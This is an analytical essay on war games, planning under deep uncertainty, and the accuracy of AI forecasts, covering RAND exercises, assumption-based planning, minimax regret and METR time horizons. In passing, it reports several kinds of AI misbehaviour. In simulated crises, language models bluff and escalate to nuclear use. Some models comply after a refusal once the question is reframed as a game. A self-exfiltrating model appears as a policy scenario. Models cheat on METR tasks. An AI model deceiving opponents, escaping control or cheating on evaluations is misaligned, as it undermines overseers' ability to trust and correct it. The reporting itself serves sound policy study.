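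In Proud Prophet, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions. Both would have advised the president in a real war. They played through stand-ins so that the several hundred other participants wouldn't know they were involved. Schelling had suggested the game and directed the control team. American officials and intelligence analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The Pentagon has blacked out much of the official report, so War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, reconstructs the game mostly from participants' accounts.

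Red opened with a biological attack on Bonn and then invaded West Germany. When Red's forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with small nuclear artillery shells. Red replied in kind, although American planners had assumed that the Soviets would stop and accept a ceasefire after such a strike. Both sides moved on to larger weapons and then to attacks on military bases that also hit cities. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger followed NATO's doctrine to its last stage and ordered a general nuclear attack, and the game's death toll reached half a billion.

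Afterwards Weinberger and Vessey discarded several ideas, including using nuclear weapons early and launching missiles on warning of an attack. They had good reason to, although the game could not show how real Soviet leaders would have behaved. The plan worked only if the Soviets stopped after a limited strike, and the Americans who knew most about the Soviets didn't stop when they played them. Weinberger learned this firsthand rather than from a report, because he had given the orders in the game himself.

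### Millennium Challenge, 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002 to test "rapid decisive operations", its concept for using superior information to defeat an enemy quickly. The exercise cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red, the hostile force in a scenario set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights, so that Blue, the American side, had little to intercept. When Blue sent him an ultimatum, he attacked its fleet before the deadline. The National Security Archive reports that Red launched its attacks from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the fleet in ten minutes.

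The controllers returned most of the fleet to the game. In August 2002, Van Riper listed his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Censors removed the number of ships that a retired naval officer had judged lost, but published accounts give between 16 and 19. The controllers counted four lost, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they reached that figure by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue.

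The restart is the best-known target of complaint, but it is the easiest decision to defend. Thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live manoeuvres, and sending them home would have been wasteful. The simulation also had a fault that prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, although Van Riper reports that correcting for this would have saved only one ship.

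The controllers' next actions are much harder to defend. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue could not muster enough troops to take four islands, the controllers made Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find the Red commander, so the controllers supplied his location every day until Blue killed him on the planned date. Van Riper was not a neutral witness, but he quotes the controllers' messages, including one about working all day to "set conditions" so that Blue could proceed.

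McCue (2003), in *The Practice of Military Experimentation*, writes that an event with only one possible outcome is a demonstration, not an experiment, and that experimenters should normally decide in advance what each outcome would mean. Joint Forces Command's plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, with no provision for dropping it. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, co-written by a member of the Red team, reports that the command's credibility never recovered and that teachers still use the exercise to show how not to run a war game. Even so, the first few days exposed a real danger to large ships from cheap weapons, a danger that Ukraine has since demonstrated against the Russian navy.

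### The games people play about AI

Designers of AI games have no equivalent of the navy's exercises at sea, because AGI does not exist yet. They have to base their rules on their own views about how AI will develop.

In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. They invest in research, make deals, spy on each other and try to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. It is a war game in the full sense because each team's decisions change what the others face. Its facilitators have looked back on 43 games played over four years, so their conclusions rest partly on memory.

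RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which ten to sixteen people play members of the committee that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players first face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. RAND has also called these exercises games, but nobody plays the other side, and the second turn is written before the players make their first decision.

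Another *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers the Two Moonshots scenario. The players hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company says it has already reached AGI and wants the government's help.

| Game | Players | Runs | Recurring finding | Built into the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Teams as the US, China and AI companies | 43 | Good endings nearly always required rivals to cooperate; agreements were hard to keep | Research leads to transformative AI |
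| Robot Insurgency | Advisers to the US president | 4 | Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed | Uncontrolled AI has already spread around the world |
| Two Moonshots | Advisers to the US president | 6 | Advice depended on whether players thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead | China begins a crash programme, and an American firm claims success |

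By late 2025, RAND's Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND now puts the total in the hundreds. Other groups have tried the approach, including the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027". *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, came out of a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

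### Language models as players

Human players are expensive and busy, so several researchers have tried language models instead. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to models from OpenAI. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but more aggressive in some situations. When the researchers had a model write out a team's discussion, the imaginary players hardly ever disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the instructions described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises another early experiment, in which models ran eight countries at once. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear war, and none de-escalated as the game went on. The 2025 paper repeated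 that game with two simple changes that any user could make, and the models escalated much less.

Newer models play more skilfully but no more cautiously. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a list of actions based on Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, and they could announce one action and take another. The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give in, even when losing badly.

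Results like these depend heavily on how the researchers set up the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of a country in a dispute over a fictional resource. Every model reached the tenth round with the same history, and only the language of the prompt varied. This changed what some models recommended, and prompts in Japanese made a nuclear strike less likely. Several models refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. In that game, only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and it would win by launching them.

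Neither of the 2026 studies had people play the same game, so they cannot show whether experts would have been more careful under those rules. Until someone makes that comparison with current models, a thousand automated runs will mostly show how one model behaves under one set of instructions. Models are more useful for checking a game before people play it. If they all find the same trick for winning, the designer probably needs to change the rules.

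### Do the games only return their designers' beliefs?

A good deal of evidence supports the objection. After the cyberattack in Robot Insurgency, the players asked for faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a response plan. In a later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players given a biological scenario proposed better biological surveillance. Each time, the designers chose the danger and the players asked for protection against it. A reader of these reports could finish with a long list of proposed protections without learning which danger is most likely.

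The funding supports the same conclusion. Donors behind the Robot Insurgency exercises include Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no reason to doubt it. But people who already believe in a danger can build it into a scenario in good faith, without interfering in the game as Joint Forces Command had to do to get the result it wanted.

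RAND says it never set out to predict anything. Girven describes the goal as preparedness, and a fire drill is useful even if the building never burns. This is reasonable as long as nobody cites the number of runs as evidence that the scenario will happen. In Two Moonshots, the players all heard the same news but disagreed about what to do, which the designers had not scripted. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted to move fast and skip the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The disagreement shows that officials most need to find out how long such a lead would last.

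Designers could test this directly by varying the rules. Suppose RAND ran Two Moonshots with twelve groups, telling six chosen at random that rivals could copy the breakthrough within six months and the other six that nobody could copy it for ten years. Giving all twelve the same briefing would only repeat whatever the designers believed about how long a lead would last. If one of the first six groups recommended a crash programme and five of the others did, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction only about 4 per cent of the time. The result would not show how quickly a rival could copy AGI in reality, but officials would know that their policy depended on the answer and could ask intelligence agencies and engineers to look for it.

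The choice of players matters as much as the rules. Germany's planners did well in 1940 partly because the officer who played the French commander in their games was an expert on Western armies, and correctly played him as slow to react to an attack through the Ardennes. No one plays China in RAND's exercises, so China cannot surprise the players. A specialist on Chinese politics in that role could ignore the $200 billion programme, or offer a deal the Americans hadn't considered.

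Sceptics should help write the games as well as play them. A sceptic who expects businesses and armies to take decades to use AI well could write a second turn in which the company's AGI is real but changes very little for ten years. The designers and the sceptic would agree before play on what each result would mean, as McCue recommends. If most groups still chose a crash programme in the sceptic's version, the original designers could fairly say that their own assumptions had not produced that choice.

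## How can planners act when they cannot trust the forecast?

The players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise could not agree how long the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead, but they still had to advise the president. They faced deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines this as when decision makers do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. An insurer faces ordinary uncertainty. It cannot know which houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate roughly how many will from past records, which nobody has for AI that improves itself.

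Officials usually ask for a forecast and then choose the policy that suits it. When uncertainty is deep, they may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or settle on one forecast and choose a plan that works only if that forecast is right. RAND researchers developed two methods that start from the plan and look for what would make it fail.

### Finding what a plan depends on

In the late 1980s, the US Army tried to plan up to thirty years ahead in an exercise called Army 21. Its planners extended current trends to describe a future world and asked what kind of army would suit it. That was reasonable while the Soviet Union looked permanent, but when the Cold War ended, the trends no longer pointed to any particular enemy. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a way to plan without choosing a most likely future, and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder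 and colleagues, 1993).

Planners first list the plan's assumptions about the future. For Army 21, Dewar and colleagues read a September 1990 draft of the army's new fighting doctrine and questioned the officers who wrote it. They found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated in the draft.

The planners then look for assumptions that are both essential and vulnerable. An assumption is essential if the plan would have to change substantially without it. The army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, but this was not essential because it would have operated in much the same way alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was essential because the doctrine depended heavily on them. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers.

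Dewar and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to collect plausible events. They told sixteen people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine they had been asleep for thirty years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the army now did. The questions showed which changes people thought possible, such as a United Nations with enough military power to enforce its own sanctions. The researchers compared the questions with the list of assumptions and chose four vulnerable assumptions to study, including the one about long-range weapons.

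For each vulnerable assumption, planners choose three things:

- Signposts are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
- Shaping actions are steps that planners take now to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if they would prefer that.
- Hedging actions are steps that planners take now so that they can cope if the assumption fails anyway.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging actions with the example of someone who needs an unreliable car for a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging.

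The same steps work for AI policy. A government that plans to test every powerful AI model before its public release assumes that an unreleased model can do little harm. A company handing much of its research to an unreleased model would be a signpost that the assumption was failing. As a shaping action, the government could require companies to limit such use until someone had tested the model. As a hedging action, it could train a team to respond to an accident inside a company.

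A signpost has to be clear and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found such signposts fairly easy to identify for technology, because an army has to demonstrate a new weapon before it can field it. They had more trouble with politics. They could not name any single event that would prove the United Nations was taking over as the world's policeman, and thought that even three interventions in four conflicts would leave room for doubt.

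Hedging can also undermine shaping. Someone who meets a dangerous animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, if a government wants an agreement with a rival to limit AI but hedges with a large secret AI programme, the rival may discover the programme and give up on the agreement.

There is little evidence of how well assumption-based planning works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove its value in the short term, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test. Dewar's best example is a manufacturer whose plans relied on the unstated assumption that the 1990s economic boom would continue. He pointed this out in late 2000, and the market fell before the company had finished thinking about it. In the army's case, the United States kept its lead in long-range weapons, so the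 danger never arose. Dewar reports that the army changed its doctrine to stress the importance of that lead, but nobody can tell whether the change helped preserve it.

The method also examines assumptions one at a time. A plan's ten vulnerable assumptions could fail in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different combinations, and no staff can write a scenario for each. A computer can easily work through them if someone can build a model of the problem.

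### Running a plan through many futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, uses computer models to test plans against many possible futures. Analysts and officials first agree on the goals, the possible plans and the uncertain factors. The analysts then simulate each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors and use statistics to identify the conditions in which it tends to fail. The officials can change the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again. Nobody has to trust the model as a forecast, because the analysts use it only to work out what would follow from each set of assumptions.

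Lempert and colleagues tested a Southern California water agency's plan in 200 futures, and it went badly over budget in about 120. Nearly all these failures occurred when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least a tenth, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The analysts then kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too wide. This cut the failures to about 30. Nobody had estimated how likely each of the 200 futures was, so the 120 failures do not mean that the first plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing.

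The defence application concerns the bombs and missiles that aircraft carry. Loeb (2005) reports that American planners used a few specific war scenarios to predict their demand for guided weapons, so the stockpile suited those wars. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, instead generated many thousands of possible twenty-year series of military campaigns. A fast model assigned weapons to targets in each campaign, and the analysts tested different mixes of weapons against all of these series.

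They found a strategy that held up over a wide range of futures, but its success depended on both the initial mix of weapons and the rules for replacing them after each campaign. An air force that uses up much of its stock in one war starts the next with only what it has had the time and money to replace, so even a good initial mix can run out. A planner who prepared for a single war would miss this. However, the study was a proof of concept that tested the strategy only in simulated wars. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues later recommended the method to the US Air Force in *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (2019), but they also work for RAND.

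### Regret, with an AI example

Analysts need a way to compare plans across futures that differ greatly. In a bad enough future every plan does poorly, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean that the plan was a poor choice. Regret is the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved:

R(p, f) = max_q V(q, f) − V(p, f)

V(p, f) is the value of plan p in future f, and max_q V(q, f) is the highest value any listed plan reaches in that future. The plan's regret is the difference between the two. A cautious planner can choose the plan whose largest regret across the futures is smallest, a rule economists call minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses this rule to rank climate policies when experts disagree about which model is right.

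Suppose a government is choosing between three AI policies. It can wait for clearer evidence. It can prepare by hiring experts, improving security at AI companies and passing emergency-powers laws. Or it can start a crash programme to build and control its own advanced AI. The table gives the value of each policy out of 100, with the regret in brackets. The numbers are illustrative.

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Rapid self-improvement | Worst regret |
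|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 (0) | 60 (15) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| Prepare | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 35 (35) | 35 |
| Crash programme | 40 (50) | 65 (10) | 70 (0) | 50 |

If AI improves itself rapidly, waiting scores 10 and the crash programme scores 70, so the regret from waiting is 60. Preparing is the minimax choice because its worst regret, 35, is lower than that of any other option.

An older rule, max-min, picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. Planners using it would choose the crash programme, which never scores below 40, but the rule doesn't account for how much the programme would waste if progress were slow. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes max-min choices as often too conservative for this kind of reason.

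Neither rule uses probabilities. A planner who is willing to state some can multiply each value by the chance of that future and add up the results:

| Chance of slow, steady, rapid | Wait | Prepare | Crash programme | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 81.5 | 77.0 | 45.3 | Wait |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 59.0 | 68.5 | 58.5 | Prepare |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 33.0 | 51.5 | 65.5 | Crash programme |

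Each policy is best under some set of probabilities, so the planner still needs estimates, but they don't have to be exact. If slow progress has a 10 per cent chance, preparing is better than the crash programme until the chance of rapid self-improvement passes about 29 per cent. Two advisers who put that chance at 5 and 20 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because they would choose the same policy. Advisers who say 20 and 40 per cent would choose different policies, so they could look for short-term forecasting questions that would help settle theirs.

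Minimax regret is therefore most useful when people cannot narrow the probabilities even this far. If they can, ignoring what they know is a mistake, because the rule gives a future with a one-in-a-million chance the same influence as one that is nearly certain.

### Who chooses the futures?

Someone still has to decide which futures to include in the table. If the government leaves out slow progress because its advisers find it implausible, the crash programme's worst regret falls from 50 to 10, making it the option with the smallest worst regret. An official who wants that programme can therefore get it chosen by excluding slow progress, without changing any scores.

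The recommendation also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds an international halt to advanced AI, which scores 20, 30 and 90 in the three futures. Its worst regret is 70, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best possible score under rapid self-improvement from 70 to 90, which increases the worst regret from preparing to 55. The crash programme's worst regret stays at 50, so it becomes the minimax choice, although neither policy has changed. A planner should be suspicious of any recommendation that depends on an option nobody would take.

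Analysts can reduce the problem by varying each factor over a wide range instead of picking a few futures by hand. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND analysts let that payment range from nothing to full compensation and varied 16 other factors. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost every level of payment above zero. Congress renewed it, though the claim that the analysis played a significant part in the debate comes only from RAND's own account.

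Someone still chooses the ranges, and the model may leave out what matters most. Institutions also become attached to their choices. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes how the Pentagon's armed services and offices negotiate a common set of scenarios. Once they approve it, nobody wants to reopen it, because a new scenario might threaten some service's programme. Futures missing from the set then get no more attention. For AI, it would help to let people who disagree strongly each add a future, and to publish how the resulting decision changes when any one future is removed.

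### What a hedge costs

Even when preparing is a wise hedge, it loses ten points in the table if AI progress turns out to be slow, and critics could then call the money wasted. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) studied defence budgets under extreme uncertainty and found that planning for unreliable information about threats means spending more on some defences at the expense of others.

Governments look for measures that avoid this regret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol where participants discussed warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" actions for the government. Strictly speaking, a no-regrets policy would have zero regret in every future, and none of the three policies in the table does. Most real measures are better described as low-regret. For instance, stronger security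 at AI companies would protect them from ordinary thieves even if progress stalled, but it would cost money and slow down their staff.

Governments often foresee a danger but fail to plan for a severe version of it, which is the case for paying for protection. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that American policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind recent crises, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had to improvise when the crises came. A government that prepares for severe cases should state in advance how much it will pay for protection, or every frightening scenario will become a reason to spend more.

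### The methods in AI policy

Writers on AI policy have begun to borrow these ideas. The Centre for Future Generations published five AI scenarios in July 2025 to inform decisions under deep uncertainty. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's strategy for competing in AI. Planners can use either approach without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

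The most direct application is *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). AI companies publish safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a trigger, such as a dangerous level of skill in biology. These triggers work much like signposts, but each company watches mainly its own models and handles each type of danger separately. Mengesha considers, for example, a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. The company, its cloud provider and the government might each wait to see what the others do.

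Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff could then find gaps before a crisis, such as two organisations that each expected the other to shut down a system. Participants might also put up money that they would lose if the conditions they had set for acting were met and they did nothing.

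This is a good use of assumption-based planning, because organisations can agree on what they would do in a crisis without agreeing on how likely it is. But Mengesha argues for the registry's benefits without running a model or testing any policy against a large set of futures. He also explains that companies may resist because committing themselves in public leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Triggers that go off too easily lose credibility and create pressure to relax them, while those that go off too late let harm build up.

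### How early must an AI signpost come?

The California water agency could wait five years between reviews because rainfall and population change slowly. AI changes faster, and as of December 2026, ChatGPT has existed for less than five years. A signpost for AI is useful only if planners see it while there is still time to respond.

Dewar and colleagues say planners should consider acting now if they would not have enough time to act later. If planners expect a warning, they should ask whether it will come early enough for them to finish the action. If they expect no warning, they should ask whether they could act quickly enough after the assumption had failed.

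The warning has to cover the whole response:

lead time needed = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a government wants security teams inside AI companies before AI can do most AI research. Outside assessors might take three months to measure and confirm a signpost, officials three months to decide, and the government another twelve to hire and train the teams. These illustrative figures add up to 18 months. If AI progress doubles in speed after the signpost appears, AI will advance as much in those 18 months as it would have in three years at the old pace. The government therefore needs a signpost that, on the old trend, would appear three years before AI can do most AI research.

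Obvious signposts would come too late for a government to hire and train teams in response. In "AI 2027", superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI passes the human level, so a government that waited for human-level AI to begin hiring would still be training its teams when superintelligence arrived. If it had begun in early 2026, when AI first made research 50 per cent faster, it would have had about two years to prepare. A major American weapon takes over twelve years to deliver, so no plausible AI signpost could come early enough to start developing one in response.

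Hidden progress shortens the warning further. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, anyone who watches only public models sees the signpost six months late. A signpost can also arrive as a crisis, which leaves almost no time to prepare. In RAND's exercises, Predd and colleagues designed the Two Moonshots scenario to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI.

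An earlier signpost is also weaker evidence. Faster research at one company might lead to rapid self-improvement, or it might stall, and a government that launched a crash programme at every such sign would waste a lot of money. It makes more sense to plan cheap, reversible steps for early signposts and expensive steps for later, clearer ones.

Governments can also shorten the time they need to respond. If the government in the example hired and trained its teams now and gave them legal authority in advance, it might need three months to confirm the signpost, one to decide and one to send them in, which would cut the lead time from 18 months to five. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends this kind of capacity so that regulators can act early and expand their response as needed. The experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi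 study of European AI policy, thought that lasting AI rules depended mainly on whether bodies such as the EU's AI Office could enforce and update them. Even a good signpost would be of little use without the teams, but the government would have to pay for them before it knew whether it needed them.

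## How well have forecasts of AI itself done?

A signpost for AI gives useful warning only if planners have a rough idea of how fast AI is improving. Most forecasters who have made numerical predictions since 2021 have underestimated progress, especially in mathematics and programming. People who predicted that AI would soon take over driving or medical work have more often overestimated it.

### Surveys and forecasts before 2025

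In 1957 Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would be able to do various tasks. The median answers were 2026 for writing a good high-school essay and 2027 for driving a truck. ChatGPT was writing passable essays by the end of 2022, about four years earlier than the median forecast. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight in Texas in self-driving trucks in 2025, which was fairly close to the forecast.

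The survey's more distant dates have been unstable. In 2022, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a larger survey a year later, after ChatGPT's release, the median date was 2047.

Forecasts of test scores can be checked much sooner. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. The record at the time was about 7 per cent. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 13 per cent, but the actual figure was 50 per cent.

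### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, just after that surprise, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the institute's summary, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. In a second account, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute lists the average probabilities that people had given to what then happened:

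| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four, so the forecasters made one large mistake rather than four separate ones. The olympiad forecast also shows the size of the error in years. The specialists' median date for a gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

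The same people instead overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but only 0.01 million tonnes were captured.

Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many of the tournament's questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Metaculus,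 a website that combines many people's forecasts, found that its combined forecasts about AI clearly beat naive baselines.

The institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of risk for the rest of the century, so the tournament didn't help show whose long-range risk estimates to trust.

### A later panel and a Millennium Prize

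In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys specialists, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. In August and September 2025 it asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

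It happened within a year, on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

The experts were right that AI would probably do it. To judge their timing, suppose they thought it equally likely in every year. A 60 per cent chance over fifteen years is then about 6 per cent a year, because 0.94^15 is about 0.4. They probably thought later years likelier, so they presumably gave the first year an even lower chance.

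The prize problem was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong analysis, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four. A forecast based on that record would have been two in six months, too low by a factor of 16.

### What METR's task-length measure shows

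Forecasters now often extrapolate a measure from METR, the nonprofit that studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In a common form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person takes, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values METR was showing in October 2026, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

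| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The two figures for Mythos imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, Mythos would succeed at 91 per cent of one-hour tasks and 34 per cent of forty-hour tasks.

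When METR revised its test suite in January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. METR's later estimate for the recent period is a doubling every 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year.

A 17-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about 17 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Nor does it mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in two days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the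 work as a whole.

The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, which is why the interval for Mythos is so wide. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the measure shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over a few months. Cheating by models makes the estimates even less certain. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June, was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three reliable.

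In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the results without assuming that each tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in ability, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. The best models passed through this easier range in 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in that period may come from the choice of scale.

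In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, says in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models lagged on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

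### Forecasts of the measure itself

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called this forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

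The expert panel forecast slower progress than the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

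There were 255 days between the start of the survey and the end of the year. METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at much the same rate as the 50% one, so two extrapolations are easy to compare with the panel:

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
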